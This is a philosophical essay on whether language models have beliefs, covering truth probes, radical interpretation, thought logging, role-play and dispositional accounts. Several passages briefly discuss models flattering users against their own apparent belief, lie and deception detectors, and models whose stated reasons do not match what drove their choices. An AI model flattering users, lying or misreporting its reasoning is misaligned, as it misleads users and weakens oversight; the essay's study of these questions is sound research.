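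In this case, a network's internals can help. If the model's activation for "blue" in that sentence resembles its activations for "the colour of grass", it is probably using the word for green. If it resembles those for "the colour of the sky", the model is probably wrong about emeralds. This test assumes we have interpreted "grass" and "sky" correctly, but it still provides evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks.

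### Lewis and all the facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, removes the limit on evidence. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the position of every particle, Karl's whole history and what he would do in other circumstances. The interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, rather than how anyone could work this out in practice.

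Complete access to a network's weights and activations would therefore give researchers less than Lewis allows, because the facts about Karl also include his surroundings and the evidence he has come across.

Lewis connects the physical facts to the mental ones with six principles, which he takes to be part of our common-sense understanding of people. Under his version of charity, Karl should have roughly the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, including any mistakes we would have made. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The other four principles concern language. For instance, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.

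Lewis expected two kinds of indeterminacy to remain. Different grammars can divide a language differently while giving every whole sentence the same truth conditions. If no interpretation satisfies all six principles perfectly, several compromises may also be equally good. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example.

Lewis would not accept that two very different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he says, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

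Even if he is right, that doesn't help much with language models, because they satisfy the principles imperfectly. Suppose a model says that a statement is true, then says that it is false when a user disagrees. We could say that the model changed its mind, that it kept its belief and chose to flatter the user, or that it never had a settled belief. Each interpretation fits some of what we expect of a believer and conflicts with the rest. The activations may favour one of them, for instance if a reliable probe gives the same score throughout. If the probes also disagree, the model is in much the same position as the thief.

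### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued that even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what the words in them refer to. To see why, imagine a world that contains only two objects, Paris and Tripoli, and interpret four expressions in two ways:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Refers to Paris | Refers to Tripoli |
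| "Tripoli" | Refers to Tripoli | Refers to Paris |
| "is in France" | Applies to Paris | Applies to Tripoli |
| "is in Libya" | Applies to Tripoli | Applies to Paris |

"Paris is in France" is true on both interpretations. On the swapped one, "Paris" refers to Tripoli, and "is in France" applies to Tripoli. "Paris is in Libya" is false on both. The same method works for any number of objects. Let π be a rule that exchanges objects with one another. A name that referred to a now refers to π(a), and a predicate that applied to x now applies to π(x). Every sentence keeps its truth value.

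The new referents can be as strange as we like. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* gives an example in which "cat" no longer applies to cats and might apply to cherries instead. Davidson accepted a similar result, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.

Full access to a network's internals doesn't weaken this argument, because the swap leaves every weight, activation and probe score unchanged.

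But the argument leaves the truth direction intact. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so the direction separates the same true sentences from the same false ones whichever interpretation we choose. The content of each belief becomes uncertain, such as whether the network believes something about Paris or about Tripoli. By contrast, reversing a CCS probe leaves the sentences' meanings unchanged but makes the probe label the true ones false.

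Putnam rejects the natural reply that "Paris" refers to Paris because of a causal connection between the city and people's use of its name. According to the London Review of Books' review of his *Reason, Truth and History*, he answers that the words we use to describe this connection are as open to reinterpretation as any others, so a theory about causes only gives us more sentences to reinterpret.

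Lewis (1984) argues in *Putnam's Paradox* that this misreads the reply, which requires the interpretation itself to match the actual causal connections, not just to make our sentences about causes true. Similarly, if the law requires a bridge to hold ten tonnes, an engineer can't comply by redefining "tonne". Lewis seems right, although his answer leaves open which connections matter.

Lewis preferred a constraint based on what the words refer to. Some classes are natural, meaning that their members share a real similarity, while most are arbitrary collections. He thought that words refer to the more natural candidates, other things being equal. He ranked silver things as a more natural class than metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things, which are green until some chosen date and blue afterwards. He weighed naturalness against how many of our sentences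 come out true.

In the two-city world, naturalness doesn't help us choose between the interpretations, because being in France and being in Libya are equally natural and just change places. It does help in a larger world, because swapping only Paris and Tripoli makes "is in France" apply to an odd collection of cities that includes Tripoli, Lyon and Marseille but not Paris.

The same constraint can exclude some rival contents for a truth direction. "True and contains no negation" is a less natural property than "true", so if both fit the network equally well, Lewis would choose truth. But "widely believed" and "what this user wants to hear" are not arbitrary in the way that "grue" is. People have words for them, and a network could easily use them. We still need evidence about how the network uses the direction to decide between these contents and truth.

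According to PhilPapers, Putnam thought the absurdity of such indeterminate reference refuted metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is a certain way independently of how we think and talk about it. He did not conclude that reference really is this indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* adds that he eventually rejected the argument.

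### Logging what a system thinks

Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's project for AI, which he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers would work out a system's propositional attitudes from computational facts about it, such as its weights, activations and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. These would replace the physical facts about Karl that Lewis starts from. Chalmers argues that finding the concepts active in a system isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

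Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is thought logging, which means building one system to keep a running list of another's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning the game, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. A more advanced log could also show the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

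No existing method comes close to this. Probes need someone to supply the sentences. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, can reveal unexpected concepts but usually not whole propositions. A model's written reasoning comes in sentences, but it may misdescribe or leave out what led to the answer.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), argues that there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to log. Better methods might not solve this problem. The abstract considers interpretivism, the view that a system has whatever attitudes the best interpretation of its behaviour and internal organisation assigns to it. If several incompatible interpretations are equally good, the log will depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject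 interpretivism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

Suppose that in one log, the chess program wants to win and believes that moving the queen will win with a probability of 0.8 and moving a rook with a probability of 0.3. In a rival log, it wants to lose and believes that the queen move will lose with a probability of 0.8 and the rook move with a probability of 0.3. If we value the outcome it wants at 1 and the other at 0, the queen move is worth 0.8 and the rook move 0.3 in both logs, so both make the queen move rational.

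The computer scientist Bryan Wilder points out that one can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. We therefore need a standard for what an agent in a given situation ought to believe, and charity provides one here. If the program wins about 80 per cent of the games in which it rates its move at 0.8, then under the rival log it is wrong about nearly every game, despite all the evidence from its training. So rationality isn't enough for us to choose between the logs until we add charity.

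Less extreme rivals are harder to exclude. The program's goal might be "I win this game" or "White wins this game". We could test this by letting it play Black. But if it has only played White, and nothing in its activations distinguishes its own side from White, there may be no fact about which goal it had before the test. Playing Black would show how it responds to a new situation, and might give it a goal it didn't have before.

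The ESPP objection is strongest in cases like this one, but they also suggest an answer, which is to limit the log to what all the acceptable interpretations have in common. Either version of the goal explains why the program moved its queen and lets us predict that it will keep trying to checkmate Black, which is enough for many purposes. Chalmers can also take the first of the abstract's two options, since propositional interpretability doesn't depend on interpretivism. But the alternatives to interpretivism can also leave several candidates, as the frog example showed.

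### The forgotten keycard

Ordinary human beliefs can be indeterminate in their details. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. Many propositions could describe this person's belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in a cupboard, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper fact about which of them the person believes.

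One could object that the person believes the keycard is at home and has no opinion about where in the home it is, which makes the belief unspecific but not indeterminate. But "at home" also has unclear limits. If the card turned out to be in a car parked outside the house, there might be no definite answer to whether the person was right. They may never have thought about the car, and nothing in their brain or past behaviour may determine whether their belief covered it.

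None of this makes us doubt that the person has a belief about the keycard. Every reasonable candidate for what they believe implies that the card isn't at the office, which explains why they ask reception for a visitor's pass. The belief's content is determinate enough to explain what they do, even if some details aren't settled.

Whether this defence also works for a truth direction depends on how much the candidate interpretations differ. "True" and "true, as far as anyone could check" give the same answer about nearly every sentence we could test, so the choice between them may matter little. "True" and "widely believed" give opposite answers about "Bats are blind", which is widely believed but false. Someone who wants to know whether a model is wrong about bats or is repeating a mistake it has recognised needs to know which of these two the direction represents. The keycard example therefore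 gives no reason to stop testing them against each other, but it does suggest that we can speak of a belief before the tests have narrowed the candidates to a single proposition.

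## Marking a sentence as true without believing it

Even if further tests show that the direction represents truth, so that the network marks the sentences on one side of it as true, the network might not believe those sentences. People treat sentences as true without believing them when they suppose something for the sake of argument, play a part or follow a novel.

Take "Holmes lives in Baker Street". Sherlock Holmes is a fictional detective, so anyone who thinks that he really lived there is mistaken. But a language model could have many different reasons to put this sentence on the true side, depending on the prompt:

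| Text before the sentence | What the true side could amount to |
|---|---|
| "Here are some facts about real Londoners." | Believing it |
| "Suppose for a moment that Holmes was real." | Supposing it for the sake of argument |
| "You are Dr Watson, who shares rooms with Holmes." | Imagining it |
| "Our walking tour treats the stories as history." | Accepting it for practical purposes |
| "This is a quiz on Conan Doyle's stories." | Tracking what is true in a story |
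| "Maria thinks the stories are history. She says:" | Tracking what Maria thinks |

A probe could give the sentence the same high score every time, though only the first case involves a mistake.

One could say that the quiz and Maria's remark do involve beliefs, but in propositions other than the ones the sentences express by themselves. Someone who knows the stories believes, correctly, that in Conan Doyle's stories Holmes lives in Baker Street. When people suppose, imagine or accept something, the proposition is the one the sentence expresses, but their attitude to it is not belief.

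A question from outside the story or game would help to distinguish belief from other ways of marking a sentence as true. If we ask, "Leaving all that aside, could a historian find Holmes in the 1891 census?", someone who believes the original sentence will say yes, while someone who marks it as true only within the story or game will say no. A probe that reads only the activation for the original sentence can't use this difference in answers.

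### Belief and acceptance

Acceptance is especially hard to tell apart from belief, because people act on what they accept. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes a version of the distinction that Cohen proposed in 1992. Accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, without judging it to be true. Scientists accept Newtonian mechanics as a useful approximation in some areas, even though they know it is not strictly true. They can choose to accept it for practical reasons, but nobody can simply decide to believe something.

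Michael Bratman drew a similar distinction in the same year. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains that, on his account, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Suppose Omar thinks his train will probably be on time. He plans on that basis when he is meeting a friend for coffee, but when he has a flight to catch, he plans as if the train will be late and takes an earlier one. His evidence and belief are the same in both cases, but what he accepts differs.

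Friedman and Duede argue that current probes cannot show whether a model believes or merely accepts what it marks as true. Researchers usually look for a state that is mostly accurate, is logically consistent, covers many topics and affects the model's output, but acceptance could meet all these conditions. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes separately, and the usual training data for truth probes vary neither.

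This is a good objection to existing experiments, but it doesn't show that probes could never make the distinction. A researcher could describe Omar's train to a model, mention either the coffee or the flight, and compare the probe's scores for "The train will be late". If mentioning the flight raised the score, the model's state would look more like acceptance. However, a model trained on stories may have learned that trains are often late just when a character has a flight to catch. The flight would then be evidence about the train, and a higher score could reflect a change of belief. The researcher would need examples in which the stakes are unrelated to the chance of a delay. Friedman and Duede accept that designing such a dataset is a research task in itself, and they would rather study models through their behaviour in many contexts.

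### Truth as the standard for belief

Philosophers often distinguish belief from imagination by saying that belief aims at truth. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with imagining this if it is false, but if the person believed it, the belief would be defective simply because it is false, even if it made them more confident in the kitchen.

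Hofweber and colleagues use this to argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. The standard for those states is how well they help predict the text, so a simplified, inaccurate picture of the world would meet it if that picture predicted the text best. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard, and the states can then become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could happen if developers connect a model to a camera or train it on text chosen for being true.

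On this view, the further training could give the model beliefs without changing the truth direction or the scores. No probe could detect this change, because whether the states are beliefs depends on what they are for.

The argument is less convincing if the standard has to match what training rewarded. Evolution favoured brains that helped our ancestors reproduce, and an inflated opinion of your own charm might help with that, but it would still be defective as a belief. If human beliefs can have truth as their standard despite this history, perhaps the states of a text predictor can too. Hofweber and colleagues admit it is unclear exactly what gives a state this standard. They also note that human raters may reward what they believe to be true instead of what is true.

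### Premises placed before a claim

A model that only supposes something should still draw conclusions from it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how the text before a claim affects its position along truth directions. In one example, the model read two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there, each described as correct or incorrect. It then read either "December" or "June" as the answer to when New York has its shortest period of daylight.

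These are the average probabilities from one of their probes on Llama2-7b. The probe was trained on answers without premises.

| Before the answer | Answer the premises support | Answer they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Premises described as correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Premises described as incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| No premises (average for all answers) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the model's output depended only on these descriptions, premises described as incorrect should not support the answer, and the probability should be 0.50 or lower. If the descriptions had no effect and the output depended only on what the model learned about New York in training, the probability should still be 0.78. The measured probability was 0.59, between the two. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, the descriptions had more effect in the version trained to follow instructions. Schouten and colleagues suggest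 that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

With probes trained on answers alone, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed the probability about as much as a relevant premise did. Training the probes on examples with premises reduced this effect to roughly half. A change in probability after added text is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred anything from that text.

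Schouten and colleagues found better evidence of inference by changing the activations. In Llama2-13b, they moved the premises towards "false" and measured the answer along the same direction. The probability of supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted answers rose. So a premise's position along this direction helps determine the position of what follows from it. But this would also happen if the model had only supposed the premise, since we draw conclusions from suppositions much as we do from beliefs.

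### What a character believes

Models also represent what other people believe. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is then true in the story, but Noor believes it is false.

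Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads predicted whether the sentence was true in the story. Probes on a smaller group of heads in the middle layers predicted whether Noor believed it, with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers shifted activations along a direction for cases where the character is wrong, the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent, so the change may partly have made the model more likely to say that characters are wrong. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes later evidence that models represent what is true in the story quite stably, but that their representation of a character's beliefs changes with wording that shouldn't matter.

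Zhu and colleagues interpret the probes for what is true in the story as reflecting the model's own belief. But Noor and her pitcher don't exist, so these probes may only track what is true in fiction. Their stories separate truth in the story from a character's belief, but not from what the model believes about the real world. A better test would separate all three. For example, in one of Conan Doyle's stories, Watson thinks Holmes is dead, although Holmes has secretly survived. "Holmes is alive" is then false according to Watson, true in the story and false in reality.

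### Conversations and role-play

The way a direction classifies answers can reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3 27B. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers, the probe began to rank wrong answers above right ones. The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give, so they trained a new one on data that included opposite-day examples, labelled by which answers were factually correct.

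This probe's rankings also reversed in some conversations. In one script, a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After the model processed this script, the probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but ranked false answers about chakras above true ones. In another script, two models argue about whether they are conscious, and the rankings switched back and forth depending on which one was speaking. The rankings changed much less after science fiction stories that a user had asked for.

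Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and has not changed what it believes. The argument between the two models supports this, since a person who took both sides of a debate would not normally change their mind with every speech. The results were also similar whether Gemma produced the conversation itself or read one written in advance. However, the researchers measured activations after the answer had been given, so these results don't show whether the changes affected what the model would say.

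Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller changes when models played historical figures such as Darwin. They scored falsehoods that the figure would have believed, using a scale on which ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the character's voice raised the scores by only 0.05. Open Character Training, a more thorough method based on a written account of the character's outlook, raised them by 0.12. Scores for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a model that had become broadly malicious after narrow training on bad advice.

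The two studies used different probes, models and prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues measured the model's answer. The placement may not explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statement in the model's own message.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers that models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. Many of the probes failed to track what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and often tracked whether an answer was likely or followed instructions. A new probe did much better after training that included prompts telling the model to answer incorrectly. Some apparent changes in what a model marks as true may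 therefore be changes in what it has been told to do. This explanation is less likely for the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, because they had already included opposite-day examples.

### A changed belief or a changed attitude

Suppose a model plays a medieval physician, and "Bloodletting cures fevers" moves to the true side. If the model has changed its belief, it should still rely on the claim after the role ends, for instance when someone asks how to treat a real patient. It should also give up the claim in response to good evidence, but not just because the user says "Stop pretending". If it has only changed its attitude, it should use the claim within the role and drop it when the role ends. A belief stored in the weights should also reappear in a new conversation that doesn't mention physicians.

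Sturgeon and colleagues tested the model by having it assert a claim and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the character's false beliefs | Reasoned from them consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | 14% | 34% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |

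The model trained on answers defended true statements 65 per cent of the time, so it didn't simply give in whenever someone disagreed. It often withdrew a false claim but kept speaking in character, which fits a change of attitude. Open Character Training produced something closer to a change of belief, but the prompt still told the model to play the character during these tests. A good actor playing Darwin would also defend Darwin's opinions and reason from them. We would need to repeat the tests without that prompt to tell whether the model had adopted these opinions.

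### Fragmented belief

A model whose verdicts change with context might still have beliefs that are available only in some contexts. Someone who accepts an account of fragmented belief like Elga and Rayo's (2021) could naturally reply this way. For example, you may know how to spell "dreamt" but be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt". You can use the information when you write the word but not when you do a crossword, so it would be misleading to say simply that you have it or that you lack it.

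A model might also have one belief about chakras when answering factual questions and another in a conversation about spirituality. The change in how the direction classifies a sentence would then reflect two beliefs rather than none. Friedman and Duede mention this as another possibility that probes would have difficulty detecting, because that requires observing the model across many contexts.

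The reply weakens the argument from context sensitivity, but it would explain too much if every change counted as a new fragment. A fragment should at least produce the same verdict whenever a similar context comes up, and the effect of random characters in Schouten and colleagues' experiments fits this poorly. We can also look at what happens when two conflicting fragments come up together. Someone who discovers they have been relying on two conflicting beliefs has a reason to give one up, whereas a debater who argues for both sides doesn't, because they didn't have to believe either speech. In the argument about consciousness, both sides were in the same text and the verdict still alternated with the speaker, which looks more like debating than fragmented belief.

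### Why a probe's score is not a credence

Even when a model has a belief, the probe's score doesn't measure how strong that belief is. Levinstein and Herrmann's uncle example showed that training fits the score to the labels, not to the model's confidence.

Suppose ten training sentences have exactly the same position along the direction, and eight are true. The probe has to give them all the same probability, p, so its total loss is

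−8 log p − 2 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.8. If we add a second copy of the two false sentences, the best value drops to 8/12, or about 0.67. Nothing in the model has changed. It may be completely certain of all ten sentences, and wrong about two of them.

Calibrating the probe, so that 80 per cent of the sentences it scores at 0.8 are true, does not solve this. If the model is overconfident and has a credence of 0.99 in those sentences, a perfectly calibrated probe will still output 0.8.

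Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring credence without a probe. We ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree, as(p), and all the ways it could disagree, ds(p). The model's credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If "yes" and similar answers have a total probability of 0.6, "no" and similar answers have 0.15, and all other replies have 0.25, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8. Unlike a probe's score, this number doesn't depend on labels. But Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would be wrong for a model that lies. The calculation also ignores replies such as "I have no idea". If a model gives that reply a probability of 0.98, and "yes" and "no" 0.01 each, its credence is 0.5.

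A single number, such as a score of 0.5, can therefore stand for states of mind that differ in important ways. You might be half-confident that a fair coin will land heads. You might suspend judgement on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, because you have thought about it and can't tell. Or you might have no view at all about a town you have never heard of.

Two people can also have the same credence and respond differently to evidence. If you know a coin is fair, your credence in heads stays at 0.5 after you see it land heads once. If you instead think every possible bias is equally likely, your credence also starts at 0.5, but it should rise to 2/3 after one head. To distinguish these states in a model, we would have to give it more evidence and see how its answers changed.

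### True, false and neither

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives another reason why a score of 0.5 is ambiguous. The model may be uncertain, or the probe may be bad at separating true from false in that part of activation space. The study counts a statement as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise.

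The researchers created statements of the last kind by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They compared several probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the statements with invented names as one or the other, even after the researchers added a "neither" option. A new method, which combined separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and read every token, did much better and also worked better on new topics.

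The new method found directions for "true" and "false" that were clearly not opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. They scored 1.93 on a measure that would be 1 for a single line and 2 for two equally important independent dimensions. So a low score for truth need not mean that the model takes a statement to be false. Moving activations along the "true" direction also affected the probability of the correct word differently from that of a random word, which suggests that the direction plays some part in the output.

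The category "neither" still combines different states. Suppose a statement needs support of at least 0.8 to count as true. For a fair coin, "heads" and "not heads" might each have support of 0.5, while a sentence about an unknown town and its negation might each have support of 0.1. Both cases count as "neither", but only the first is half-confidence. The invented names mainly test whether a probe can detect that a model has no view, but a probe could also succeed by picking out strange names. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that researchers can't be certain an invented name never appeared in the training text.

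Fiction is a useful comparison because its names can be familiar even though they refer to nothing real. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true in a cartoon. They classified these statements as neither true nor false of the real world.

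In one experiment, 21 models were given 100 fictional or invented statements followed by a true one, and asked whether the last was true, false or neither. After statements with invented names, models often changed their answers on more than half of the true statements they had called true without the added text. Familiar fiction generally had less effect. A list of imaginary towns gives no reason to doubt that Surat is in India, so these changes do not look like responses to evidence. The models may have taken the list as a sign that "true" no longer meant true of the real world.

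## Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The best tests for telling belief from role-play depend on what a model does afterwards, such as whether it still recommends bloodletting once it stops playing a medieval physician. Some philosophers think such patterns of behaviour are what it is to have a belief, not just evidence of one. On this view, a truth direction would be at most a sign of a belief.

### Dispositionalism

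*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) treats believing as being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. If Maria believes that the milk has run out, she will tend to say so when asked, buy milk when she passes a shop, decide against making pancakes and feel surprised if she finds a full carton. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions a stereotype. Maria has the belief if she matches the stereotype closely enough, whatever in her brain makes her match it.

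People can also match a stereotype only partly. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel discusses someone who sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as though they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say that she has the belief or that she lacks it. Her occurrent judgement differs from her dispositional belief, so a device that read her judgements perfectly could still misidentify what she believes.

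The rival view, representationalism, identifies a belief with an inner representation that plays the right causal role. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that this assumes too much about how the mind is built. For instance, representationalists have to specify which representations cause a given action, which may be as hard as deciding whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or the one about the train. In *Superficialism About Belief* (2025), Schwitzgebel calls his own view superficialism because it makes belief depend only on what a believer would do and experience, not on the deeper structure that produces those actions and experiences. Since experience is part of the stereotype, a language model with no experiences could match only the rest of it.

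Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the account and deny that it has an advantage in halfway cases. A common worry about dispositionalism is that beliefs should explain behaviour, and "Maria buys milk because she is disposed to buy milk" explains very little. A dispositionalist can answer that the belief involves many other dispositions, so someone who learns why Maria bought milk can also predict that she won't make pancakes.

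### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett also looked for belief in patterns of behaviour, but he made prediction the test. You could predict a chess computer's next move from its physics or its design, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his view, a system has beliefs if you can reliably predict what it will do by taking this stance.

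This can make beliefs look like convenient fictions. Dennett's answer, in *Real Patterns* (1991), was that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every item. One of his examples was a grid of black and white dots, made by adding random errors to a set of stripes. For 900 dots, a full list takes 900 bits. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, you can describe the stripes and then specify the errors, which takes about

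900 × (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 422 bits

plus a few for the stripes. If half the dots are wrong, the same formula gives 900 bits, and mentioning the stripes no longer helps. Now replace the dots with 900 yes-or-no decisions. If we can predict nine out of ten of them by attributing beliefs to a system, those beliefs are a real pattern in the same sense, even if no part of the system corresponds to any of them.

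Dennett reported a programmer's remark that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark described the program's play well, although nothing in the program stated such a rule. Smith and colleagues describe how the same could happen with discovered attacks, in which a player moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. A program that searches through possible moves might often play discovered attacks even though each one arises separately from the search and they share no internal feature.

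In an earlier paper, *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Dennett questioned the idea that beliefs could be found written in the brain. In his example, surgeons try to make Tom believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland by adding the right sentence to his brain. When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother, and the friend asks the brother's name. If Tom is still rational, he will realise that he is an only child and take the claim back. If he doesn't notice the conflict, he is too confused for us to credit him with the belief. Similarly, moving the activation for one statement to the true side does not give a model a belief if everything else it does stays the same.

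### Two shopping assistants

Imagine two AI systems that do Maria's shopping. The first has an excellent truth direction. When Maria writes that she has finished the milk, the activation for "The milk has run out" moves to the true side, but the later layers never use it. The system doesn't order milk, suggests cereal for breakfast and tells Omar there is plenty of milk left.

The second assistant has no truth direction, and no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in its activations. But it orders milk, suggests toast instead of cereal, tells Omar that the carton is empty, and cancels the order when Maria finds a second carton.

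Dennett's account implies that the second assistant believes the milk has run out and the first does not. Schwitzgebel's account also favours the second, at least as far as behaviour goes. A truth direction is therefore neither sufficient for belief, since the first assistant has one, nor necessary, since the second has none.

The first assistant is less controversial, because a representationalist can agree that it lacks the belief. Harding's criteria also require a network to use the information in its activations. Smith and colleagues suggest that, under the intentional stance, an explicit representation might be sufficient but not necessary for belief. That seems right only if a state must affect what the system does to count as a representation.

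The second assistant must keep some record of the milk, or it could not cancel the order later. Representationalists can argue that this record is the belief, even if it is spread out or nonlinear. A dispositionalist can accept that there is a record but deny that belief requires any particular kind. So if a probe fails, a representationalist has a reason to look for a better one, while for a dispositionalist it remains open whether the assistant has the belief.

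### How well belief predicts what models do

Researchers can measure whether language models show the patterns that Dennett had in mind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, standing for a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions. They gave models details of 500 patients and asked 16 questions about each patient's risk of chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They did the same for players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and for the results of social science experiments. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

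logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

where z is the degree of belief, logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)), and α and β depend on the question. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode any behaviour at all, and calling it a belief would mean nothing.

For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some answers ranked the other answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Using two numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. For example, acting whenever the probability is above one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one, but weaker models often required a higher probability before betting.

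It is less clear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. In two models that reasoned in writing before they answered, about half the variation in the probabilities they stated for a given case depended on which reasoning the model happened to write. Some of the pattern therefore belongs to the particular conversation rather than to the weights that all the model's conversations share.

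A model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to its pattern of behaviour. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models chose one option and named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni estimated from 400 pairs how much weight a model gave each attribute, then used these weights to predict its choices on 100 new pairs.

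Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 1.5 for safety and 1 for adherence. Drug B is two levels better than drug A on safety and one level better on adherence, but one level worse on efficacy. Safety contributes 3 points in B's favour and adherence 1, while efficacy counts 2 against it, so the model should choose B, mainly for its safety. If it chooses B but gives adherence as its reason, the stated reason does not match the inferred one.

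Across four model families, the weights predicted 80.4 per cent of choices, but the attribute a model named matched the inferred one only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were near ties. Freedman and Toni then retested 314 mismatches with one attribute's ratings removed from the prompt. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the named attribute, so the inferred attribute was usually the better explanation.

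Freedman and Toni, with Schwitzgebel's view in mind, call this a weak form of "superficial belief". They measured something closer to a preference, because the prompt supplied all the facts and the model only had to decide how much each one mattered. But their results are also a reason for caution in research on belief, because a model's answers about itself are just more behaviour, and may not match the rest of what it does.

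### Behaviour first, internals second

Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, and propose that researchers study a model's behaviour across many settings before looking inside it. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and suggest varying its training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much earlier conversation it can draw on. The tests should be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis about it were false.

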